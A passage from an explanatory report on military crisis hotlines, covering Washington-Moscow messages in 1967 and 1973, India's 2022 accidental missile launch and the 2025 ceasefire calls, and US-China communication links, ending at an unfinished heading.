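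The objection has force, because soldiers die while a defence that could have protected them is still being tested. Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save four lives a month, so a three-month trial would lead to 12 more deaths. Suppose also that the gun has a 10% chance of having a fault that would eventually make it shoot down a friendly aircraft with 150 people aboard, and that the trial would certainly find the fault. The trial would then save 15 lives on average, three more than would be lost to the delay. A one-month trial that found 70% of such faults would do better, because it would save 10.5 lives on average and lose four, for a net gain of 6.5.

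If the only friendly aircraft nearby were helicopters carrying 20 people, the three-month trial would save two lives and lose 12. Even the short trial would lose more lives than it saved. The right amount of testing therefore depends heavily on where the military will use the gun. Commanders could send it immediately to an outpost with no friendly aircraft nearby, and keep it away from airports until the trial is over.

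These calculations assume that the gun works. An untested gun that misses its targets saves nobody, and the soldiers relying on it may give up other protection. The calculations also leave out escalation. If the aircraft belonged to a nuclear-armed neighbour, shooting it down might lead to more deaths than those of the 150 people aboard, and a month's delay to find the fault would be well worth it.

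## The Washington-Moscow hotline

Testing and approval rules cannot catch every error before a weapon enters service. When one gets through, a government may have only hours to convince a rival that it did not mean to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct link for such messages in 1963. The US government has since declassified many messages from two Middle East wars, often with notes showing the minute operators sent and received them.

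### Slow messages in 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Their leaders wrote to each other mostly through embassies, where staff had to translate, encode and cable each letter. Nikita Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which outlined a settlement, took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled giving urgent coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. On 28 October Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his acceptance of the final deal, which saved several hours.

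The idea of a direct link was older than the crisis. According to the official history printed with the agreement in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963), Washington proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962. Moscow made a similar proposal in July, but only as part of a much larger disarmament plan. After the crisis, the Americans proposed the link separately, and diplomats signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The link opened that August.

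### How the link worked

The hotline used teleprinters, not a red telephone. Operators typed messages in English from Washington and in Russian from Moscow, and each government gave the other four sets of machines that printed the sender's alphabet. Each leader could therefore choose his own words, and the recipient's translators worked from the original.

Officials preferred written messages to phone calls because people easily mishear speech, especially through an interpreter, and a leader on the telephone feels pressure to answer at once. Staff can check a text word by word, and a leader can discuss it with advisers before replying. But text doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. In 1967 American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier, Alexei Kosygin, and the Soviet operators answered "Comrade Kosygin". President Johnson addressed him that way in his first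 message, and the Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

To encrypt its messages, each country prepared tapes of random characters and gave copies to the other country's embassy in its own capital. A teleprinter represented each character as five binary digits. The sending machine compared these with the next five digits on the tape, and transmitted a 1 wherever the two differed and a 0 wherever they matched. If the message had 10110 and the tape had 01100, it sent 11010. The receiving machine repeated the comparison with an identical tape, which turned 11010 back into 10110. Nobody without the tape could read the message, and neither government had to reveal the ciphers it used for its own secrets.

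The main circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' own messages and served as a backup. The backup was needed because a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer reportedly each cut the cable by accident. If the cable were out of service 2% of the time and the radio 5%, and their faults were independent, both would be out only 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, compared with 175 for the cable alone. Operators also exchanged test messages around the clock, often passages of literature, so that they would discover a broken circuit before a leader needed it.

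A 1971 agreement added satellite circuits. It kept the original circuits running until both sides agreed that they no longer needed them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*. A 1984 agreement added fax machines, which were faster than teleprinters and could send maps and charts, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America* (1984). A map can show where a stray ship or aircraft is without translation. The link later moved to computers, with e-mail for the leaders' messages and a chat program for the operators.

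### The Liberty message, June 1967

Kosygin sent the first substantive message on 5 June 1967, hours after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. Before then the two governments had used the link only for tests and New Year greetings, according to *Hot Line*, a page on the private history site The Liberty Incident. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had the line extended to the White House. The leaders exchanged 20 messages in six days.

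On 8 June, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. The US Sixth Fleet sent aircraft to help. Egypt was already accusing the United States of fighting on Israel's side, and American warplanes flying towards its coast could have seemed to confirm the accusation.

Johnson wrote to Kosygin that the flight's "sole purpose" was to investigate and asked him to tell the "proper parties". The message reached Moscow at 11:24 a.m. Washington time. Within an hour Kosygin had passed it to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and replied to Johnson. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow told him that preventing such misreadings was one reason the hotline existed. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, thought the message had made a big impression on the Russians.

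The State Department documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* make this success look less clear-cut. An American official had already telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same explanation at 10:15. At 10:40 the fleet ordered its strike aircraft to return, so Johnson's message, sent at 11:17, described a mission that was already over. The message was also inaccurate. It mentioned aircraft from one carrier, but the fleet commander had ordered eight armed attack aircraft from two carriers, with fighter cover, and had authorised the pilots to destroy the Liberty's attackers if necessary. If Soviet ships had watched those aircraft sink a torpedo boat, Johnson's assurance would have looked like a lie.

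### A threat on the same link

Two days later, Israel was still advancing into Syria, a Soviet ally, despite United Nations calls for a cease-fire. At 8:48 a.m. on 10 June, Kosygin wrote over the hotline that unless Israel stopped within hours, Moscow would take "necessary actions", "including military". Thompson checked the Russian original to make sure the word "military" was there, which he could not have done with a remark on the telephone.

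Some of Johnson's advisers worried that a polite reply would look like backing down. Johnson sent a calm one, reporting Israeli assurances that the firing had stopped. He also approved turning the Sixth Fleet eastward. Richard Helms, the CIA director, expected Soviet submarines to report the move to Moscow at once. Kosygin answered that his own contacts in Damascus contradicted the Israelis. The Americans had no embassy there to check with, and a senior official warned Israel's ambassador that if the assurances were wrong, Washington would lose credibility with Moscow. By noon the fighting was dying down.

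Kosygin's threat raised the tension, but Johnson also learned from it how much the Soviet Union cared about Syria. An under secretary left the White House meeting early to press Israel for a cease-fire. A threat can therefore help end a crisis if the recipient has some way to meet the demand.

The hotline was much quicker than the embassies had been in 1962. The table gives Washington times for seven of Kosygin's messages, from the documents above and the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

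| June 1967 | Sent from Moscow | Received in Washington | Reached Johnson | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 6:07 p.m. | 6:10 | 6:15 | 8 |
| 7 June | 8:18 a.m. | 8:23 | 8:34 | 16 |
| 8 June | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 | 10:31 | 43 |
| 8 June | 12:20 p.m. | 12:23 | 12:30 | 10 |
| 10 June | 8:48 a.m. | 8:52 | 9:05 | 17 |
| 10 June | 9:44 a.m. | 9:52 | 10:05 | 21 |
| 10 June | 11:31 a.m. | 11:34 | 11:43 | 12 |

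Even the quickest message took longer than the seven minutes that Blair's timeline gives a president to decide on a nuclear launch. Faster equipment would have helped only a little, because translation and delivery alone took 5 to 16 minutes, and a reply needed the same steps in reverse. The link suited a crisis that lasted hours or days.

The hotline could also move faster than the rest of a government. On 6 June Johnson proposed a cease-fire with an Israeli withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and meanwhile his ambassador at the United Nations agreed to a cease-fire without a withdrawal. The Americans took this better offer, though Thompson thought they would probably have accepted the withdrawal.

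### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and after more than two weeks of fighting the superpowers arranged a cease-fire, which soon broke down. On 23 October, Brezhnev used the hotline to accuse Israel of "treachery" and ask for joint measures to enforce the cease-fire (Brezhnev, 1973, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). Nixon replied 34 minutes after the first copy of the message arrived, blaming Egypt for the breach but promising to press Israel.

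The most dangerous message of the crisis went through the Soviet embassy instead of the hotline. On the evening of 24 October 1973, the embassy passed on a letter, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), proposing to send Soviet and American troops to Egypt together. Brezhnev wrote that if Nixon refused, Moscow would have to consider acting "unilaterally", and he asked for an immediate reply. Before midnight the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, but it did not deliver an answer to the embassy until 5:40 a.m., according to the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. For about six hours, Moscow could detect the alert but had no official explanation of it.

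The silence was largely intentional. Nixon later wrote that words were not working and that the crisis called for "the shock of a military alert". Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, also wanted to shock the Soviet leaders into giving up any plan to intervene. Brezhnev's next letter was conciliatory. Dobrynin (1973) reported to Moscow that Kissinger was plainly pleased with it and admitted he had not been sure of such a response. Two days after the alert, Nixon, in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, finally used the link to explain it. He quoted Brezhnev's own threat back to him and said Washington had taken it seriously. (Even then the quotation was slightly wrong, with "act promptly" in place of "act jointly".)

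Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, credits détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s, with preventing a serious clash. A New York Times article, summarised by Russia Matters and based on newly declassified documents, blames the near-collision on "bad crisis management" rather than Soviet aggression. Both explanations suggest the equipment mattered less than how leaders read each other's motives. On the night of the alert, Kissinger and the White House chief of staff thought Moscow was exploiting a president weakened by Watergate.

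### Links below the leaders

Messages between leaders over the hotline are too slow to prevent a collision between two ships. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often shadowed and harassed each other, sometimes close enough to scrape hulls. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles, and to use agreed signals to indicate their intentions. Naval officers from both countries meet privately to review complaints. The US Navy reported far fewer dangerous encounters after the agreement, though relations were also improving, which may explain part of the decline.

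Nuclear risk reduction centres, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, handle routine notices. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by February 2023, or almost six a day. Most of these notices reported movements of missiles and bombers. In 2016 the Obama administration also used the centres to warn Moscow about interference in the American election, but it is hard to tell whether the warning had any effect.

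The deconfliction line in Syria, set up in 2015, was also busy. At its height, officers spoke several times a day. In April 2017 the Americans used it to warn Russian troops before firing missiles at a Syrian airbase. Moscow announced that it was suspending the line in protest, but the line was working again within weeks. It was less successful in February 2018, in the clash that Steins attributes to Russia misreading an American reply. James Mattis, the American defence secretary, instead told senators that Russian commanders had assured the Americans that the attackers were not their people, although many turned out to be Russian mercenaries. If he was right, the warning reached officers who could not stop the attack or would not admit to it.

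A week after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two militaries opened another line, between US European Command in Germany and the Russian defence ministry. An official told Reuters that by late November the Americans had used it once, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In June, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the hotlines worked and that Moscow wanted to keep the agreements on announcing ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. He did not say which hotlines he meant. Six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington and Moscow were holding no arms control talks.

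| Link | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline (1963) | Working, if Ryabkov's remark covers it |
| Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | Renews itself every three years; neither side appears to have withdrawn |
| Risk reduction centres (1987) | Probably still carry notices of launches and exercises; New START notices have ended |
| Syria line (2015) | Unclear; Russia's role there shrank after its ally Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 |
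| US European Command line (2022) | Unclear |

Without the New START notices, the centres' staff get less daily practice. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they needed to reduce nuclear risks. New notices of missile movements would be a practical way to start.

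### Threats to the channels

Steins, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, sorts the dangers into technical attacks and diplomatic misuse. A cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can burn out electronics, might disable several circuits at once. An extra cable would not prevent this kind of common-mode failure. He proposes a network of hardened stations that relay messages for each other by satellite, radio and land line, without needing GPS or the internet.

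The Institute for Security and Technology has developed this idea into a last-resort system called CATALINK. A leader's staff would type a message on a simple device, the Puck, which would encrypt it. A second device, the Broker, would pass it to a mesh network, which can route messages around failed stations. The design would be open for anyone to inspect, so no government would have to trust a rival's secret equipment. It would also be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that the software meets its specification.

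This is a sensible use of simplicity, but if every government used the same design, one undiscovered flaw could disable the system for all of them. They could reduce that risk by each writing their own software to a shared standard and keeping their old hotlines. In December 2025 the institute still described CATALINK as a blueprint, and no nuclear-armed state appears to have adopted it.

Forgery is a newer problem. In 2022 several European mayors held video calls with someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv. For crisis links, Steins suggests checking the sender's fingerprint, iris, face or voice. He considers voiceprints easy for different countries to adopt but also easy to misuse, and iris scans more secure but harder to agree on. Leaders may also refuse to give a rival their biometric data.

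A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, seems a better main defence. A new message from an intruder without the 1963 tapes would have come out as gibberish. But an intruder who knew the exact wording of a real message could have changed characters in transit by flipping the right digits. A digital signature would expose the change. It would not show that a general had the president's permission to send the message, though a biometric check could help with that.

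Governments can also refuse to answer, as Beijing has done with American calls, or use a line to make threats, as Steins says Russia did in Syria. He proposes voluntary rules that would commit governments to answer at any hour and avoid messages that escalate a crisis. A promise to answer cannot force a government to reply, but it makes silence easier to interpret. If operators have replied to every test for a year and then ignore an urgent message on a working circuit, they are probably under orders not to reply. A ban on threats is harder to justify, because it might have led Kosygin to wait until Soviet forces were moving before telling Johnson how seriously he took the attack on Syria.

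### Do hotlines prevent war?

Comparing crises with and without hotline messages cannot show whether the messages reduce the risk of war, because leaders use the link most when they are most afraid. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 crises, 200 are grave and 800 are mild. Without a message, 20% of the grave crises and 1% of the mild ones lead to war. A message always halves the risk, and leaders send one in 160 of the grave crises and 40 of the mild ones. About 16 of the 200 crises with messages would then end in war, as would about 16 of the 800 without. The rate of war would be four times as high in crises with messages (8% against 2%), even though every message made war less likely.

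The bias can also make a useless link appear to work, because leaders who want to avoid a war are more likely to write to each other and to compromise. In June 1967 Johnson and Kosygin both wanted the fighting to stop, and they were also negotiating at the United Nations. The officials who praised the Liberty message had helped to manage the crisis, and Thompson gave his account more than a year later. In 1973 the worst moment passed without either side using the hotline, even though it was working.

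The hotline saved time. Khrushchev's letter took nearly 12 hours to arrive in 1962, whereas Kosygin's reply about the Liberty reached Johnson 66 minutes after Moscow received Johnson's message. Speed matters when a misunderstanding is growing and both leaders want to correct it.

A link cannot create that wish. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although it had working lines to Washington, and the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the links between nuclear powers had neither tempered nor solved the war. But this is a harsh test, because hotlines exist to prevent wars that start by mistake, and Russia's leaders chose this one. A fairer test is whether the links have helped keep American and Russian forces from fighting each other. They have not fought over Ukraine, but fear of nuclear war would explain that just as well.

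A hotline costs very little compared with the military forces whose use it might help prevent, so even a small reduction in risk would justify keeping it. But it helps only if someone thinks to use it, and nobody in Washington appears to have thought to use it during the false alarm of November 1979.

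## India and Pakistan: an accidental missile launch and a military hotline

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and a hotline has linked their army headquarters since 1971. In March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and India took two days to explain publicly what had happened. In May 2025, after four days of deliberate attacks, officers used the hotline to agree on a ceasefire.

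### Seven minutes from Sirsa

The missile was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It left a mobile launcher near Sirsa, in northern India, on 9 March 2022. Pakistani air defence officers detected it at 6:43 p.m., while it was still over India, and then saw it turn suddenly, according to a military statement reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The missile flew for about seven minutes and came down at the boundary wall of a small house in Mian Channu, as The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’* recounts. It killed nobody. It carried no warhead, but the officers could not have known that from radar.

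Pakistan's military spokesman told reporters about the intrusion on 10 March. The next day Pakistan summoned India's chargé d'affaires to protest, and India's defence ministry commented only after that, according to The Wire's *India Expresses Deep Regret Over Accidental Firing of Missile at Pakistan* (2022). The ministry said a "technical malfunction" during "routine maintenance" had caused the launch, and it ordered an inquiry. The Jerusalem Post's *Pakistan demands joint probe into 'accidental' India missile fire* (2022) reports that Pakistan wanted to take part in the investigation.

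### The connectors

The Air Force gave a different explanation in August 2022. It blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures and dismissed them, according to Janes. One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court, and the Air Force's reply described the accident in more detail.

A road convoy with loaded launchers was about to move as part of an inspection. The convoy commander should first have made sure that every missile's "combat connectors" were unplugged from a junction box, but he did not. The commander of one launcher then fired a missile. According to Organiser's *IAF discloses factors behind accidental firing of BrahMos Missile* (2024), the Air Force said that the crew knew about the connectors and failed to stop the launcher's commander.

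Sharma accused an air commodore and a squadron leader of overriding safety warnings. He also said he could not have prevented the launch, which the Air Force disputes, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). It is still unclear why anyone gave a launch command during an inspection. The launcher's commander may have thought he was running a drill with the missile disconnected.

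On either side's account, safety depended on people unplugging a connector, noticing if nobody had, or obeying a warning. The American standard for weapon safety, MIL-STD-882E, ranks procedures and warnings as the weakest ways to control a hazard. A stronger control would have been a physical interlock that kept the firing circuit open whenever the launcher was not on alert, or until a higher headquarters sent a code. The launcher either had no such interlock or had one that did not work.

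The missile's route was another weak point. The missile passed several waypoints, so someone had probably loaded a flight plan. If crews kept a harmless default route in the launcher in peacetime, such as one ending in empty Indian desert, an accidental launch would be much less dangerous. Loading a real route would take extra time in a war, but that delay is acceptable for a launcher on its way to an inspection.

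India does not appear to have said whether anyone could have destroyed the missile in flight. Test missiles often carry a device that can blow them up by radio command. Militaries usually leave it out of combat missiles, partly because an enemy might learn to trigger it. Accounts differ on which kind this was. FORCE's *Defence Minister Addresses the Parliament on Missile Misfire into Pakistan* (2022) describes it as a practice version, but the Air Force called it a combat missile in court. Even with such a device, the crew would have had to realise what had happened and send the command within seven minutes, and sooner to keep the missile out of Pakistan.

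### Why the existing channels did not help

The hotline connects the two countries' directors general of military operations (DGMOs), who are senior army officers. Writers often say it is used weekly, which would keep it tested. In 2005 the two governments agreed to upgrade it and to open a second hotline between their top diplomats, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005). There appears to be no public evidence that India used either hotline before its press statement of 11 March. An Indian officer may have called privately, but Pakistan's protests suggest that its government had not received an acceptable explanation.

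A call could hardly have reached the right people during the missile's seven-minute flight. A call straight afterwards would have been useful, because an Indian officer could have said that there was one missile, that it had no warhead, and that no more would follow. Pakistani radar crews could have checked for themselves that no more were coming. One obstacle was that the hotline links army officers but the missile belonged to the air force, so the news had to pass between services before anyone could call.

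The two countries also have an agreement on missile tests, signed in October 2005. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs as *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, requires each country to give at least three days' notice before a five-day period in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The notice goes through foreign ministries and embassies, not the hotline. The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the border, and the planned impact area at least 75.

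The agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos, or air-defence missiles, two of which India tested on the day of the signing, as Dawn reported. Adding cruise missiles would make planned tests less alarming, but an accidental launch would still come without the required three days' notice. It might even make an accident look more like an attack, because Pakistani officers would be used to receiving notice before every Indian cruise missile test.

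### Why Pakistan did not retaliate

An Indian government lawyer told the Delhi High Court in March 2023 that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He was defending the dismissals, so he had a reason to stress the danger. Pakistan protested and complained to the United Nations but did not respond with force.

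The missile's harmless landing is a better explanation for Pakistan's restraint in the first two days than India's admission or the short flight time. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, stresses that the missile hit neither civilians nor a military target. A single missile without a warhead also makes little sense as an attack. India's admission cannot explain the restraint because it had not yet come, and the short flight time does not explain it because Pakistan could have retaliated later.

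Relations were also fairly calm. Tensions had eased in the preceding months, according to BusinessLIVE's *India says missile fired into Pakistan was an accident* (2022), and a ceasefire had held since February 2021 along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. Pakistani leaders therefore had less reason to suspect an attack. But where the missile landed was a matter of luck. Even without a warhead, a missile that size could have killed people if it had hit a crowded house, and Pakistan's government would then have found two days of silence much harder to tolerate.

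### Four days of fighting

The calm had ended by May 2025. Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites on 7 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds that India used cruise missiles, including the BrahMos, against Pakistan for the first time, and that both countries used drones to attack each other for the first time. If a crew had accidentally launched a BrahMos that week, Pakistan would have had little reason to believe it was an accident.

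Both governments tried to limit their attacks but had trouble making those limits clear. On the night of 7 May, Pakistan apparently sent drones against Indian towns and bases. India struck Pakistani air-defence sites the next morning and described this as a response of "the same intensity". But Pakistan's military had publicly denied sending any drones, so many Pakistanis saw India's reply as a new attack. Some of the Indian drones also went to Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities, which may have seemed disproportionate even to Pakistanis who believed India's account. A hotline call could have done little about this, because Pakistan denied the raid that India was responding to.

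On the last night of the fighting, Pakistan fired ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, and India hit at least eleven sites. One was the Nur Khan airbase, which shares a military compound with the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations. At 7:30 the next morning, Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later, the defence minister said no such meeting was scheduled.

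An Indian weapon may also have gone astray near a nuclear site. Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff at the time, said in August 2026 that the air force had sent loitering munitions (drones that circle in search of a target and dive on it) to look for radars around Sargodha. According to Brut's *Operation Sindoor* (2026), Chauhan said that a drone that finds nothing eventually comes down, and that one "must have" hit the nearby Kirana Hills, which public reports link to Pakistan's nuclear programme. In May 2025 the air force had denied striking the hills.

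If Chauhan is right, this could have caused accidental escalation, since nobody had ordered an attack on the hills. It also shows why a drone's behaviour when it finds no target matters as much as its ability to recognise one. Flying back over empty land before coming down would have been a safer default, if the drone had enough fuel left. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* argues that Chauhan presented the operation as a controlled success but revealed a risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

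### The calls of 10 May

The timeline below uses Indian time, half an hour ahead of Pakistan's. It combines the Stimson Center's reconstruction with statements by Indian officials in The Federal and in Newslaundry's *India and Pakistan announce agreement to ‘stop all firing and military action’*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 a.m. | Washington announces that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
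| 9:15 | Pakistan's DGMO calls on the hotline; his Indian counterpart, Rajiv Ghai, does not answer |
| About 11:30 | Washington announces that Rubio has spoken to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar |
| 12:37 p.m. | Pakistan's embassy in New Delhi asks for a hotline call |
| 1:15 | The DGMOs speak briefly |
| 3:35 | They speak again and agree to stop all firing at 5:00 |
| 5:25 | President Trump announces the ceasefire |
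| About 6:00 | India announces it |

More than six hours passed between Pakistan's first call and the agreement, and no source attributes the delay to the equipment. India says Ghai was in meetings. The Stimson Center thinks his government was more likely deciding what he should say. Chauhan later said India had deliberately kept Pakistan waiting, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026).

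India also kept attacking after Pakistan asked to talk, which in Chauhan's account happened at about 10 a.m. When the head of the air force asked whether he should still strike Sargodha, Chauhan told him to go ahead and to pick two more targets. He said one of India's principles was that it would always deliver the last strike. Two governments cannot both follow that rule, because each would have to answer the other's final attack. The rule also makes the hotline riskier to use, since a government that expects its request for talks to bring a last round of strikes may put off calling. Chauhan has an interest in portraying India as in control, and Pakistan's military rejects India's version of how the fighting ended. In August 2026 it said that an Indian documentary had distorted the chronology and the ceasefire, according to The Express Tribune's *ISPR rejects Op Sindoor documentary* (2026).

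Within hours of the ceasefire, India accused Pakistan of breaking it. The next day Ghai sent a hotline message warning that India would respond "fiercely and punitively" to further violations, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). The DGMOs spoke again on 12 May, about five hours later than planned, and reaffirmed the ceasefire, according to Greater Kashmir's *India, Pakistan DGMOs reaffirm ceasefire pledge in hotline talks* (2025).

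### Who ended the fighting?

Trump said the ceasefire followed "a long night of talks mediated by the United States". Pakistan's foreign minister also credited Saudi Arabia and Turkey, according to MPR News' *India and Pakistan agree to a ceasefire in US-mediated talks* (2025). India says the two DGMOs arranged the ceasefire themselves. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in June 2025 that India "has never accepted mediation", as quoted in Singh's *A Personal Snub* (2025). The dispute soured relations between Trump and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and has not ended. In August 2026, Chauhan hinted that Trump could announce the ceasefire first because Pakistan had leaked it to Washington, according to Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026).

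Each government's account suits its interests. India has insisted since 1972 on settling disputes with Pakistan without outsiders, Pakistan welcomes outside involvement, and Trump wants credit for making peace.

The order of events suggests that the United States played a large role. Rubio had spoken to Munir before Pakistan's first recorded call on the hotline, and he reportedly told Jaishankar that Pakistan was willing to stop. The Stimson Center concludes that no other outside government was as effective. But India's overnight airstrikes had also given Pakistan a strong reason to stop, and nobody can separate their effect from Rubio's.

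Jaishankar reportedly told Rubio that any proposal had to come through the military hotline, which the two officers used to settle when the firing would stop. An intermediary might have garbled those terms. Rubio announced that the two countries had also agreed to talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site, but India promptly denied this. A similar disagreement about when the ceasefire began could have led to more deaths. Most likely, American diplomacy helped persuade the two governments to talk, and the hotline let them turn their willingness to stop into orders for their forces.

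### A rule for the next accident

In 2025 both governments wanted to stop fighting, and the hotline gave them a way to do it. The same hotline apparently went unused after India's accidental missile launch in 2022, when India had an embarrassing mistake to explain and no agreement on missile tests set a deadline for doing so.

The two governments could agree that whoever detects an unintended launch must tell the other side's Director General of Military Operations within, say, 15 minutes what type of missile it is, where it will probably land and whether it is armed. Duty officers would need advance permission to make that call, because an officer who has to ask a minister first will probably wait until somebody knows whom to blame. A government could still misuse the rule by calling a real attack an accident, so the other side would keep watching for more launches while it listened.

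Such a rule would take little effort to adopt, but relations are poor. CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026) reports that the two countries summoned each other's top diplomats on 3 October 2026 over a border incident. Pakistan said Indian forces had killed two unarmed civilians. India rejected the allegation and said those involved had crossed the border illegally.

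## Channels between the United States and China

American officials who called Beijing during crises have sometimes waited for days or never got through, whereas in May 2025 an Indian general kept Pakistan waiting four hours for a hotline conversation. The United States and China have nevertheless kept making agreements about how to communicate, and those of autumn 2026 partly cover accidents involving AI.

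### Calls to Beijing

The two presidents have had a secure telephone link since 1998, and the two defence ministries have had one since 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) recounts how Chinese officials responded when Americans used these links or other means to reach them.

| Year | Event | What happened to the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days, and China suspended military contacts |
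| 2001 | A US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Chinese officers feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reassured his counterpart over the defence link |
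| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had entered American airspace | China's defence minister refused Austin's call |

The 2020 call succeeded partly because unofficial contacts between experts from the two countries had already passed China's fears to the Pentagon. Both sides also had time to arrange the call because nothing had gone wrong yet. Milley reportedly promised to telephone before any attack (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

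### Why Beijing stays silent

One explanation is that the Chinese system cannot answer quickly. In an interview (Mishra 2024, *China*), the nuclear policy specialist Tong Zhao describes reports that a telecommunications office in the leadership's Beijing compound receives messages on the defence link and decides which military body should get them. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* lists four stages for a call: notifying the other side, agreeing to talk, scheduling and talking. The procedure allows 48 hours for a response. In 2024 the Chinese defence minister did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so he could promise little even if he answered. Junior officials who talk to a foreign government on their own initiative risk accusations of foreign influence.

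A second explanation is that Chinese leaders fear hotlines would make risky American operations safer for the Americans. On this view, if the US Navy knows it can use a hotline to avoid a collision, it may fly more surveillance missions along the Chinese coast. Hu Bo, who directs a maritime strategy centre at Peking University, writes that major powers in a crisis want to prevent incidents, limit the adversary with little sacrifice, and preserve their own freedom of action. He also argues that because China is militarily weaker than the United States, it cannot be as open about crisis management as Moscow was during the Cold War.

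Silence can also be a way to apply pressure. Wang Xue, a scholar at Nanjing University, writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve". She presents this as a way to prevent accidental escalation, presumably because uncertainty makes the other side more careful. The Chinese defence ministry said that China refused Austin's call in 2023 because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, doubt that communication links can resolve the deeper conflicts between the two countries.

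The three explanations fit different cases. Slow decisions could account for the 12 hours in 2001, but not for 2023, when Beijing decided to refuse and gave a reason. Fear of encouraging American operations fits the collision near Hainan better than the balloon, which was China's own intrusion. Pressure fits both 1999 and 2023. Beijing can delegate when it wants to, since China has at least six hotlines along its disputed border with India that let battalion and brigade commanders talk immediately.

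China Brief concludes that when Beijing does not answer, its leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. This fits the 2020 call, which they answered because they feared an attack. But an American officer whose call goes unanswered cannot tell whether Chinese leaders are calm or still arguing. Not answering is also safer once an event is over, as it was when Austin called after the balloon was already down. A malfunctioning drone might fire again while Beijing was ignoring calls to show its resolve.

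Freeman and McFarland want Washington to keep negotiating but stop relying on these links in a crisis. They favour contacts that Beijing is less likely to suspend, such as quiet meetings between designated officials and unofficial talks between retired officers. The two governments held regular talks in the 1950s, although neither recognised the other. Those talks were reportedly little more than shouting matches, but Freeman and McFarland say they are credited with reducing the risk of war.

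### The agreements of 2024 to 2026

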